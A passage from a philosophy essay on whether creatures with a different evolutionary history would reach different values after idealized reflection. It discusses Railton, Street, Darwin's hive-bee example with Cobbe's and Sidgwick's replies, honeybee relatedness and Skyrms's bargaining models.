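# Evolutionary contingency and the values we would endorse on reflection

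## What idealized reflection is and where it starts

People tend to value their own survival, put their children before strangers and feel that they owe something to those who have helped them. Natural selection plausibly played a large part in this. Evolutionary contingency is the claim that a different evolutionary history would have produced different attitudes. It becomes a problem for moral philosophy when combined with the idea that what is valuable is what we would endorse if we knew enough and thought about it for long enough. Reflection has to start from attitudes a creature already has, so we can ask whether creatures with a different evolutionary past would end up with different values and, if so, whether anyone has made a mistake. The answer bears on how much authority we can claim for our own values, and on proposals to work out what humanity as a whole would want if it knew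 more.

### Why philosophers appeal to reflection

The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin and wants to drink it. When the man learns what it is, he no longer wants to. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, draws the usual conclusion that the mistaken belief may explain why the man drinks, but we would not say he has a reason to.

Many philosophers think that a person's good depends on what she wants, but they have to say which wants count, because ignorance can lead her to want what would be bad for her or not to want what would be good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the marriage would be a failure, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. The most influential solution is the full-information account, which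 holds that what is good for someone is what she would want if she had full information about the world and about what each of her options would be like. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who have elaborated or endorsed it.

Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts with an actual person, A, and imagines him with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no defects in his reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want himself to want if he were in A's actual situation. The question is deliberately indirect. A+ has nothing left to learn, so he doesn't want more knowledge for himself, but he may well think that the ignorant A should want some.

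Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's view, drinking clear fluids is therefore good for Lonnie, whatever he craves. Learning the facts need not remove the craving, as learning that the supposed gin is petrol removes the wish to drink it. Railton claims only that Lonnie, once he understood the consequences, would no longer want his craving to determine what he drinks.

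What A+ recommends depends on what A is like, including his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Railton accepts that some people's constitutions may make rather unappetizing things essential to their flourishing, and he thinks it wishful to rule this out in advance. His account concerns what is good for an individual, which he distinguishes from what is morally good. Others extend the approach to value in general. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what an idealized version of you would value determines what you should value.

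### Where reflection begins

To recommend anything, Lonnie-Plus has to care about something, such as Lonnie's comfort or health, as well as know the facts. Such states are called evaluative attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses the term for desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements that something is good, right or a reason for acting, whether or not the person is conscious of holding them. The term also covers what Street calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective, non-linguistic dispositions to experience something as called for. A chimpanzee has such a tendency if it experiences a threat to its offspring as demanding a response. Street thinks natural selection acted directly on these tendencies and only indirectly, through them, on our considered judgements.

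Idealized reflection is the reflection a creature would carry out with full information, no errors of reasoning and enough time. Its starting point is the whole set of evaluative attitudes the creature has when it begins to reflect, including those it will later reject.

Correcting factual mistakes is only part of that process, because a person's evaluative attitudes can also conflict with one another. Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which they no longer conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method for reaching this state dominates moral and political philosophy. On the usual account, a person begins with considered judgements, those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and without a stake in the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle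 and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until her judgements fit one another, her principles and the known facts. In the "wide" version, she must also consider all the rival principles and the arguments for and against each. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this, so full reflective equilibrium is an ideal that people can at best approach.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the original judgements keep during reflection. A "narrow" equilibrium permits only minor changes to them. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, which good reasons can defeat. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, so a person may undergo something like a conversion and end up with a moral outlook discontinuous with her first one. Because these views differ on how far reflection can change a creature's judgements, anyone who predicts where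 it would lead has to say which view they assume.

### Realism, anti-realism and error

Realists and anti-realists about value disagree about whether a person who endorses a value after completing her reflection has discovered that the thing is valuable or made it valuable by endorsing it. Philosophers draw the line between the two views in several places. Street defines realism as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including the attitudes we would have after reflection. Anti-realism, in her sense, is the view that evaluative truths depend on the attitudes of valuing creatures.

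The word "all" matters because almost everyone agrees that a person can have a reason to see a doctor without judging that she has one, so the two sides cannot be disputing independence from that single judgement. Street asks whether the truth would change if the whole set of attitudes were different. She applies this question to Railton's account with the example of Ann, who would want herself to want a long life if she were fully informed. On Railton's account, longevity is then part of Ann's good. If Ann's attitudes changed so much that she would no longer want this even with full information, longevity would no longer be part of her good, so Street classes the account as anti-realist.

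Railton presents it as a realist account of value. He requires value to be independent of whether we think it exists, and even of whether we have good reason to think so, which is a weaker requirement than Street's. Street considers an objection on his behalf, that the link between Ann's good and her informed desires does not itself depend on what Ann wants. She replies that if facts about value are facts about attitudes, they cannot also be independent of those attitudes. The discussion below uses "realism" and "anti-realism" as Street does.

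Under anti-realism in this sense, people can still be wrong about their reasons. Street illustrates this with a constructivist view, on which a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it would be among that person's judgements in reflective equilibrium. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's later formula for constructivism, which says that the judgement must withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgements about reasons. Suppose a man thinks that someone's belonging to an out-group is a reason to treat that person worse. He also thinks that differences in treatment need a justification, and he has been relying on false beliefs about the group. If he corrected those beliefs and compared the prejudice with the rest of what he values, he could no longer hold it. The prejudice is therefore a mistake by the standard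 of his own attitudes, even if he never reflects on it. But if his other attitudes still allowed the prejudice after full reflection, this kind of constructivist would have no ground for calling it an error.

Some realists, such as David Brink, also recommend reflection, but they treat reflective equilibrium as a source of evidence about moral truths that hold whether or not anyone reflects. David Enoch, whose objection Sobel reports, thinks that this is the only natural reason for idealizing anyone's attitudes. We charge a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to show a time that does not depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would do and there would be no point in improving the watch. Sobel answers that anti-realists have their own reason to idealize, because a desire formed with accurate information, unlike one formed in ignorance, responds to what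 the option would really be like. Whichever of them is right, two people may follow the same procedure and disagree about whether its result constitutes value or is only evidence of it.

### The argument from evolution to value

With these terms in place, the argument at issue runs as follows.

1. Evolution shaped our starting points and could have shaped them otherwise.
2. Reflection works from its starting points.
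3. So creatures that had evolved differently would end their reflection with different values.
4. If value is what reflection endorses, value differs with evolutionary history.

The first step combines a claim about causes with a claim about what would have happened if those causes had been different. The best-known illustration is Darwin's remark that people reared like hive-bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers. Street claims more generally that if our basic evaluative tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would also have been very different, in loosely corresponding ways. She does not deny that culture, history and reflection also shaped those judgements, and she offers the evolutionary story as informed speculation.

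For the second step, Street argues that nobody can assess all of their evaluative judgements at once. To examine some, they must rely on others, at least temporarily. If reflection could begin without any values, the starting points that evolution supplied might not affect its result. The second step only rules out reflection that begins this way. Street also argues that a distorted starting point would distort the reflection, but the second step does not require this.

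Reflection that begins from different starting points may still reach the same end. An old method for finding the square root of 2 shows how this can happen. It averages a positive number with 2 divided by that number, then repeats the step with the result. Starting at 1 gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Starting at 10 gives 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.415 and then 1.414. Each step works from the number before it, yet the difference between 1 and 10 disappears. Starting at −1, or any other negative number, leads instead to −1.414, so the sign of the starting number affects the end result but its size does not. If reflection works from its starting points, the difference between us and another evolved species could likewise disappear, as the difference between 1 and 10 does, or persist, as the difference between 1 and −1 does.

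The argument therefore needs a further premise between its second and third steps, namely that *reflection does not erase the initial difference*. Anyone who accepts this and the first two steps should accept reflective divergence, the claim that creatures with different starting points would still hold different values after idealized reflection. Reflective convergence is the opposite claim. Either could be true of some values and false of others, so two species might agree about cruelty after reflection but still disagree about solitude. How much that mattered would depend on which disagreements remained.

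Rawls granted that the principles we settle on may depend on the course our reflection takes as well as on the judgements we start with, and that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. A human and a member of another species might then reach different principles only because they considered the same arguments in a different order, as two humans might. To attribute the difference to evolution, one would have to compare the whole range of outcomes open to each species and find that the ranges differ.

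The fourth step depends on a condition that only an anti-realist accepts. A realist can grant every earlier step, including the missing premise, and still deny that value varies. She will conclude that at least one of the two species has reached a false conclusion despite reflecting as well as it could. But anti-realism does not supply the missing premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Humean constructivists allow that different attitudes may lead to different reasons even under ideal conditions, while Kantian constructivists expect everyone to arrive at the same reasons.

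Even an anti-realist can resist the wording of the fourth step through rigidification, which means fixing the meaning of "good" by the attitudes that she and her community actually have. When she describes a world in which we evolved differently, she still uses the word in that sense, so she can say that the same things would have been good there, although nobody there would have valued them. Street points out that the other creatures can do the same with their own word. The two communities would then be talking about different things, and no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would show whose sense was better. Street therefore still counts the view as anti-realist. A rigidifying anti-realist can accept the fourth step if it is reworded to concern what each kind of creature could truly call good. Street finds this idea in the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that if we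 had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, there is a good sense of "value" in which we could truly have called them values.

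## Darwin's hive bees and Sidgwick's reply

Darwin's remark about hive-bees is part of his account of conscience in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874). He thought the moral sense was by far the most important difference between humans and other animals, and he wanted to explain it as a naturalist would. His main proposition, which he called highly probable, was that any animal with well-marked social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours.

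Darwin did not think that every such animal would acquire the same conscience as ours. He observed that various animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he thought a sense of right and wrong could vary in the same way. As an extreme case, he imagined people reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

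It is reasonable to read Darwin as describing people with a different evolutionary history, although the word "reared" suggests only a different upbringing. The example works only if the imagined people have instincts like those of bees, and a child who grew up in something like a hive would still have human instincts. Later in the chapter, Darwin also attributes the bees' hatred of their nearest relations to natural selection.

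### How a social animal acquires a conscience

Darwin begins his explanation by asking why a man who saves himself and leaves a companion to die may regret it bitterly, although his wish to survive was the stronger desire at the time. He thinks our social instincts prevail afterwards because they last longer, even though they are not generally stronger than hunger, lust, vengeance or self-preservation.

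Darwin explains conscience by the difference between brief desires and lasting social instincts. Hunger disappears once we have eaten and is hard to recall vividly, but an animal that lives in a group always feels some attachment to its companions. If it satisfies a desire at the expense of this social instinct, and its memory is good enough, it will keep comparing the instinct, which is still active, with its faint recollection of the desire. The comparison causes dissatisfaction or even misery, and the animal resolves to act differently in future.

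Darwin illustrates the process with swallows, which often migrate in late autumn and leave their nestlings to die. While the mother is feeding her young, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than her urge to migrate. But the urge to migrate is more persistent, and she leaves at a moment when the nestlings are out of sight. The urge ends when she completes the journey. Darwin says that if she had a very active mind, she would then be unable to stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger, and would feel an agony of remorse.

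In Darwin's account, once the members of a group can express their wishes in language, their common opinion about how each should act for the public good becomes the chief guide to conduct. They care about this opinion because of their sympathy for one another, which Darwin calls the foundation-stone of the social instinct. Habit strengthens both sympathy and obedience to the group, until a person may follow his conscience without a struggle.

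Any animal that met Darwin's conditions would have this combination of lasting attachments, brief impulses and a memory that lets it compare them. The content of its conscience would depend on which instincts lasted, how far its sympathy extended, what its community needed and what the community's members praised. Darwin thinks animals sympathise only with members of their own community. He also says the word "ought" seems merely to imply awareness of a rule of conduct, whatever the rule's origin, and notes that we even say a pointer ought to point.

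Consciences can differ without any difference in biology. Darwin repeats a magistrate's story about a man in Western Australia who believed he owed it to his dead wife to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed for some months, grew thin and said he could not rest or eat, then disappeared, killed a woman and came back in good health. Darwin infers that breaking a rule which a tribe holds sacred can produce the deepest feelings, even when the rule has no basis in the social instincts beyond regard for the community's judgement. The politician and writer John Morley argued in an 1871 letter, printed in part by the Darwin Correspondence Project, that Darwin had given natural selection some of the credit due to "social selection", in which a community passes on its ideals through opinion, law and custom. The more this process shapes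 conscience, the less we can infer about evolution from a difference between two consciences.

The theory is also hard to apply to bees. Darwin assumes that the worker's conscience would side with the killing. Yet workers feed their brothers for weeks before they turn on them, and the hostility is seasonal. A worker with a long memory might therefore, like the swallow, regret what she had done to her companions under a passing impulse. She would regard the killing as a duty if her lasting attachment were to the colony as a whole, or if the other workers praised her for it. Darwin says that the instinct evolved for the good of the community, but an instinct can benefit a colony without making any bee care about the colony's good.

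### The replies of Cobbe and Sidgwick

Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer and campaigner for women's rights, knew Darwin and had recommended Kant's ethics to him. In her essay *Darwinism in morals*, she treated the bee example as the saddest part of his theory. The essay first appeared in 1871, and The Spectator mentioned it on 15 April that year. Darwin later dated it to April 1872, but the 1872 date belongs to the book in which she reprinted it.

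Cobbe believed that the basic principles of morality are necessary truths, which we know by intuition as we know the axioms of geometry, but that applying them takes observation. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a field to learn whether it is such a triangle. She therefore accepted that duties vary with circumstances. For example, there would be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food. She objected that Darwin allowed the principles themselves to be reversed. She could not see how benevolence, however far one stretched the idea, could include what worker bees do to drones. If a conscience could equally well approve of that, she thought, it would be like a compass needle with no pole to point to, and there would be no right and wrong outside our own minds.

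This last step does not follow from the example alone, since a realist such as Cobbe can reply that the bees' consciences would be mistaken. Cobbe also doubted that such a conscience could arise. She argued that some societies had killed old people or infant girls for thousands of years because it was useful, but that none had come to see the killing as a moral obligation. Darwin's story from Western Australia counts against a claim this general, since the man did see killing as his duty. But it is a single anecdote about revenge and the fear of a spirit, so it does not show that usefulness to a community can turn into a sense of obligation.

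The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's book in the *Academy* of 15 June 1872. Cambridge University Library's catalogue entry for *Moral Sense-45 Printed Material* lists the review among Darwin's papers. Sidgwick thought Cobbe had misunderstood Darwin. He argued that even the bees act for the good of the hive, so the principle of promoting the general welfare stays the same while circumstances change what it requires. Darwin quotes him as also saying that "A superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution" of the population question. At least two online transcriptions, including one of Darwin's *Descent of Man* that dates the text to 1871, print "popular question" instead. "Population" is very probably right, because Darwin's answer concerns ways of limiting a population and nothing in the passage explains "popular".

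Sidgwick's remark adds reflection to the example. Darwin had described the conscience a bee would have once it became intelligent. Sidgwick supposes that an intelligent bee would go on to examine the practice of killing, recognise its purpose and look for a less harmful way to achieve it. Such a bee could give up the killing and still want to limit the number of bees in the hive.

But a bee would prefer a milder method only if she already minded harming the drones or accepted some principle on which their welfare counted. Sidgwick could expect her to accept such a principle, since he thought that reason requires each of us to give weight to the good of others. A bee who cared only about the colony's survival and did not find that principle compelling would have no reason to prefer mildness for its own sake. Sidgwick's remark therefore depends on the bee either starting out with sympathy for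 the drones or being able to reason her way to concern for them. Whether reflection would change the mind of a bee without that sympathy is a question for the later debate about convergence.

Darwin answered both critics in a note to the second edition. He said that, judging from the habits of "many or most savages", human beings solve the problem by female infanticide, polyandry and promiscuous intercourse, so one may well doubt that the bee's method would be milder. This is evidence about what people have done, often under scarcity. But Sidgwick had predicted what a superior creature would aspire to, and people can aspire to something better than their customs.

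Darwin could have drawn a better answer from his own account of human conscience. In the same chapter he says that as sympathy and self-command grow stronger through habit, and as reasoning becomes clearer, a person will feel bound to act in certain ways regardless of any passing pleasure or pain. Such a person might declare, with Kant, that he will not violate the dignity of humanity in his own person, though Darwin says no "barbarian or uncultivated man" could think this. So Darwin believed that reasoning changes what people feel bound to do, but he did not consider whether it would do the same for the bee.

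Darwin replies that Cobbe overlooks the fact that the bees' instincts evolved for the good of the community. This would not have satisfied Cobbe, who denied that benefiting the community makes an act right. A killing that helps the hive is the sort of case she had in mind. She had also predicted that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would destroy human virtue. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in the permanence of virtue rested on so weak a foundation.

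Sidgwick came to think that the dispute mattered little. In his 1876 article, *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice*, he accepts that the theory of evolution implies our moral faculty developed from something else, but denies that the theory has much bearing on ethics.

### What honeybees do

Darwin explained the killing of drones and young queens by its benefit to the community. This fits his wider account of morality, which appealed to the natural selection of groups rather than individuals, according to Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*. Since W. D. Hamilton's work in the 1960s, biologists have also considered how closely the members of a colony are related, because a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help relatives that are likely enough to carry copies of it.

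Honeybees have an unusual pattern of relatedness because fertilisation determines their sex. A queen's fertilised eggs develop into females, which become workers or queens depending on how the colony feeds them. Her unfertilised eggs develop into males, called drones. So a drone has a mother but no father, and all his sperm carry the same genes. Relatedness here means the average share of a worker's genes that a relative also carries through common descent.

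Suppose first that the queen has mated with one drone. Half of a worker's genes come from her father, and all her sisters have the same ones. The other half come from her mother, and a sister has an even chance of carrying each of these. Her relatedness to a sister is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A brother has none of the father's genes, so her relatedness to him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Workers do not mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs. A worker's son would carry half of her genes, so her relatedness to him would be 0.5.

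Now suppose that the queen has mated with *k* drones, who father equal numbers of her daughters. Any two workers still share a mother, which contributes 0.25 to their relatedness. They have the same father with probability 1/*k*, and a shared father adds 0.5. A worker's average relatedness to her sisters is therefore 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. A sister's son carries half of that sister's genes, so the worker's relatedness to him is half as large, or 0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

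| Number of fathers (*k*) | Sister | Sister's son | Brother | Own son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A colony can raise only so many males, so workers' sons compete with the queen's sons for food and space. If all the workers have the same father, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers. With two fathers in the colony, she is equally related to both, and with more than two she is more closely related to her brothers. Honeybee queens commonly mate with ten or more drones. Selection can therefore favour workers who destroy one another's eggs and leave the queen's alone. Honeybee workers do this, and biologists call it worker policing. It is so effective that nearly all the drones in a colony with a queen are her sons.

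Relatedness may not fully explain policing. Workers who lay eggs do less of the colony's other work, so the rest have a reason to stop them however many times the queen has mated. Policing also occurs in some ants and wasps whose queens usually mate once. Still, the relatedness figures show that a colony's members can have conflicting genetic interests. Each worker would pass on more of her genes by replacing a brother with a son of her own, while most of her sisters would pass on more of theirs by preventing it. Policing would have been a good example for Darwin. A worker with a conscience might want to lay an egg, know that the whole hive disapproved, and think it her duty to destroy the eggs of others who had given in to the same temptation.

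Workers expel the drones in autumn because the mating season has ended and the drones, which do not forage, eat honey that the colony needs for the winter. The queen can produce more drones in spring. Relatedness cannot explain why workers help to rear drones in spring but drive them out in autumn, since a worker's relatedness to her brothers is 0.25 in both seasons. Colonies that have lost their queen, or whose queen has not yet mated, often keep their drones for longer. Darwin was right that workers bring about their brothers' deaths and that the colony benefits, but they usually do this less directly than his word "kill" suggests. They stop feeding the drones and drag them out of the hive to die of hunger or cold.

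Darwin was less accurate about the queens. When a colony is about to divide, the old queen normally leaves with a swarm before her daughters emerge from their cells. The first daughter to emerge may then sting her rivals to death in their cells, and if several emerge together they fight. Most of this killing is therefore between sisters. A reigning queen may attack the cells of developing queens, as Darwin supposed, but when workers raise a successor to an ageing queen, mother and daughter sometimes live in the same hive for weeks. Darwin also supposed that nobody would interfere, which is truer of the killing of drones than of queens. If the colony is going to send out further swarms, workers guard the remaining cells against the queen who has already emerged.

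## How far evolution could have given us different starting points

Darwin imagined people with the instincts of bees. Whether evolution could have produced an intelligent species with attitudes so unlike ours depends on how much selection shaped our attitudes and how differently it could have shaped them. Street's argument, the best known, gives stronger support to the claim that selection shaped our values than to the claim that it could have shaped them differently.

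### Street's evidence

People's values vary enormously, but Street thinks some very basic judgements recur in most cultures and periods. She lists six and contrasts each with an opposite that hardly anyone accepts.

| Common judgement | Opposite |
|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. |
| If something would benefit my family, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. |
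| We owe more to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more to strangers. |
| If someone has treated me well, I have reason to treat them well. | I have reason to harm them. |
| An altruistic person deserves admiration and reward. | An altruistic person deserves dislike and punishment. |
| If someone has harmed me deliberately, I have reason to shun them or seek their punishment. | I have reason to seek their company and reward them. |

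An animal with the opposite attitudes would walk off cliffs, seek out predators and attack its own young, and its tendencies would soon die out with it. Street says that if most people held such attitudes, this would be powerful evidence that selection had not greatly influenced our values.

She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to experience another chimpanzee's help, such as grooming or sharing food, as a reason to help in return, though she admits that this needs more testing. *Critique of Sharon Street's Evolutionary Account Against Moral Realism* (Campbell, 2022), an article in an undergraduate journal, collects some published doubts about such comparisons. David Buller argues that similar behaviour depends on similar ecological conditions, and that we know too little about our ancestors' environment to say which living primate is the best model for them. Frans de Waal and his colleagues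 found that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber when another monkey got a grape for nothing, and suggested that the monkeys might have expectations of fairness like ours. Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon reply that human ideas of fairness differ between cultures, so there may be no single human idea for the monkeys to share.

Street thinks selection shaped our judgements only indirectly, through simpler tendencies that our ancestors had long before they had language. Selection can act on a trait only if some of the variation in it is genetic. People who disagree about a judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" probably do so mainly because of their culture or upbringing, so she does not think we inherit such judgements. But she finds it plausible that genes once explained much of the variation in a tendency to respond to help by helping.

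Street uses other animals to illustrate how different basic tendencies would have changed our judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like bonobos, we would feel drawn to sex with all kinds of partners in all kinds of circumstances. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might devote ourselves to the community and see our own survival as good only when it was useful to others.

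Her list and her animals support different conclusions. Selection would remove most of the opposite attitudes from almost any social species. The list is therefore evidence that selection influenced us, but it also suggests that selection could not have reversed the judgements on it. The animals are better evidence of contingency, because lions, bonobos and social insects exist. But none of them has all the opposite attitudes. A male lion that kills another male's cubs spares his own, and a worker bee that dies defending her colony protects her relatives.

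### What might differ between species

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson went further than Street. They imagined an intelligent species that considered it highly moral to do things we find repugnant, including cannibalism, incest, killing one's parents and eating one another's faeces. They pointed out that many animals do some of these things. If we had descended from a different stock, they thought, we might do them too and feel certain that they were right. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019), the historian of science Robert Richards argues instead that a radically different moral system is impossible, though he accepts that our morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Darwin proposed.

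The two sides may have different kinds of starting point in mind. A species could lack moral judgement altogether. It could make moral judgements without having norms of kin care, reciprocity or fairness. Or it could have all these norms but weigh them differently and apply them to different individuals.

Most of Ruse and Wilson's examples concern food and mating. In the preprint *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, but allows that disgust which protects us from disease may be an exception. A species with another diet and other diseases could easily find different things disgusting, and it might moralise its disgust as many people do. But we can infer little about cooperation from this, because an intelligent species that loved rotting meat could still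 keep its promises.

Creatures able to make moral judgements may be rare. Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* that learning, tool use and the recognition of individuals have evolved repeatedly, even in insects, but intelligence like ours has evolved only once on Earth. She suspects that it began as a sexual display, like the peacock's tail. If so, few species anywhere will be able to reflect on their values, though we can't infer from this what those few would value.

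An intelligent species might also have rules without regarding any of them as specifically moral. The psychologist Elliot Turiel found that American children could distinguish moral rules from mere conventions by about age three, which might suggest an inborn capacity. Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, describe later findings that count against this. Some studies found that the distinction appeared only in the late teens. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Brazilians tended to call this immoral, while Americans found it repellent but merely unconventional. If people learn the distinction from their culture, another species might draw it differently or not at all.

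### Pressures on any social species

The case for convergence is strongest for the broad norms of cooperation. Suppose an animal can lower its own fitness by *c* to raise another's by a larger amount *b*. Skyrms (2007) explains why such help cannot spread in a large population where animals pair at random. Helpers and non-helpers meet the same mix of partners and receive the same amount of help, but only helpers lose fitness by giving it, so non-helpers leave more offspring. Helping can survive only if helpers meet one another more often than they would by chance.

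This can happen through kin selection, among other ways, since relatives tend to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, *r* must be more than 1/3. Full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, meet this condition, but first cousins, with 1/8, do not.

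Reciprocal altruism can favour helping between unrelated animals that meet repeatedly. Suppose each meeting is followed by another with probability *w*. An animal that plays "tit for tat" helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever its partner did last time. Two such animals each gain *b* − *c* per meeting and meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average, so each expects to gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). An animal that never helps gains *b* from a tit-for-tat partner at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is therefore better if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *wb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

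Neither rule is specific to humans. Any species whose members live among relatives will be under some pressure to favour them, and any species whose members can recognise one another and expect to meet again will be under some pressure to reciprocate. Vallstrom argues on similar grounds that every evolving society faces pressure to cooperate. For example, two hunters with unreliable luck can each survive a bad week if whoever has spare meat shares it.

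But *r*, *w*, *b* and *c* depend on how a species lives. A fish that releases its eggs into open water and swims away cannot care for its young. In lions, the rule that favours parental care can also favour infanticide. A male is usually unrelated to the cubs of the male he has displaced, so killing them harms none of his kin, and their mothers become fertile sooner. Levy and Levy add that Hamilton's rule can predict conflict even between parents and their offspring. Species that face the same pressures may therefore protect very different individuals.

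### Fairness and the divided cake

Kin care and reciprocity do not settle how to share something that nobody has a special claim to. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms considers two people who find a cake. Each writes down a demand, and if the demands add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. When experimenters asked people to divide a dollar among themselves, all of them split it equally. Self-interest alone does not explain this. If one person demands two-thirds of the cake and the other one-third, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. The same is true of any two positive demands that add up to the whole cake.

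Skyrms therefore uses the cake to represent a number of expected offspring. Individuals inherit their demands and meet at random. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms analyzes a version with three possible demands, which he calls modest, fair and greedy. Each receives the following share of the cake.

| Own demand | Partner is modest | Partner is fair | Partner is greedy |
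|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy (2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Let *m* be the proportion of the population that is modest and *g* the proportion that is greedy. A modest individual always gets 1/3. A fair one gets 1/2 unless its partner is greedy, so it averages (1/2)(1 − *g*). A greedy one gets 2/3 only from modest partners, so it averages (2/3)*m*. Each type becomes more common if it does better than the population's average and rarer if it does worse.

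The result depends on the starting population. If the three types are equally common, modest and fair individuals average 1/3 and greedy ones average 2/9. As greedy individuals become rarer, fair ones do better and eventually take over. If instead 50 per cent are modest, 40 per cent greedy and 10 per cent fair, modest and greedy individuals average 1/3 and fair ones only 0.3, so fair individuals die out. The population settles at half modest and half greedy. Everyone then averages 1/3, although everyone would get 1/2 in a fair population. A lone fair newcomer would average only 1/4, so the population cannot improve gradually.

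*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) estimates how often a population falls into such a trap by simulating the division of ten dimes from 100,000 random starting populations. Equal division took over in 62,209 cases. Another 27,469 populations ended with a mixture of individuals demanding four dimes and others demanding six, and most of the rest ended with demands of three and seven. Across different coin sizes, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to equal division. Occasional random changes of strategy would eventually free a population from a trap, but the wait could be extremely long. For a population of 10,000 divided between demands of four and six to escape, 1,334 of those demanding six would have to try demanding five at the same time.

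Positive correlation changes the result, as it does for helping. In Skyrms's second model, individuals meet their own type more often than by chance. If a fraction *x* of the population is of some type, a member of that type meets another with probability *x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) instead of *x*. Greedy individuals now waste more of their meetings on one another, so without fair individuals the population settles at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, with an average of 1/3 for both. A fair newcomer meets another fair individual with probability 0.2 and a modest one with probability 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. It averages (1/2)(0.7) = 0.35, more than 1/3, so fairness spreads. Skyrms shows that every starting population containing all three types now reaches equal division. By the same calculation, a fair newcomer does better than the others once the correlation exceeds 1/6.

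Correlation can arise just because individuals deal with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each bargained with the eight around it and then copied the most successful. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, in about sixteen generations on average. When they gave each player new random partners in every generation, equal division took over in about 68 per cent of trials. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* also reports much more reliable convergence in spatial models.

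The figure of 62 per cent counts all starting populations as equally likely. Nobody knows where real populations began, so these percentages are not the odds that an actual species would evolve fairness. Skyrms makes only a modest claim for his bargaining models. Correlation can also work against fairness, since greedy individuals would prosper if they could seek out modest partners.

The models also assume that the two players are in the same position. Suppose instead that each can see which of them is larger, and that everyone demands 2/3 when larger and 1/3 when smaller. This wastes no cake. If each individual is larger in half of its meetings, it averages 1/2, as it would in a fair population. An individual that always demanded 1/2 would get its demand when larger and nothing when smaller, for an average of 1/4. Unequal division is therefore stable as well. In a species with permanent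 castes, or with one sex much larger than the other, some individuals might always get the smaller share. Even if many species come to divide things equally between individuals they treat as equals, they may differ in which individuals they treat that way.

### The evidence from human societies

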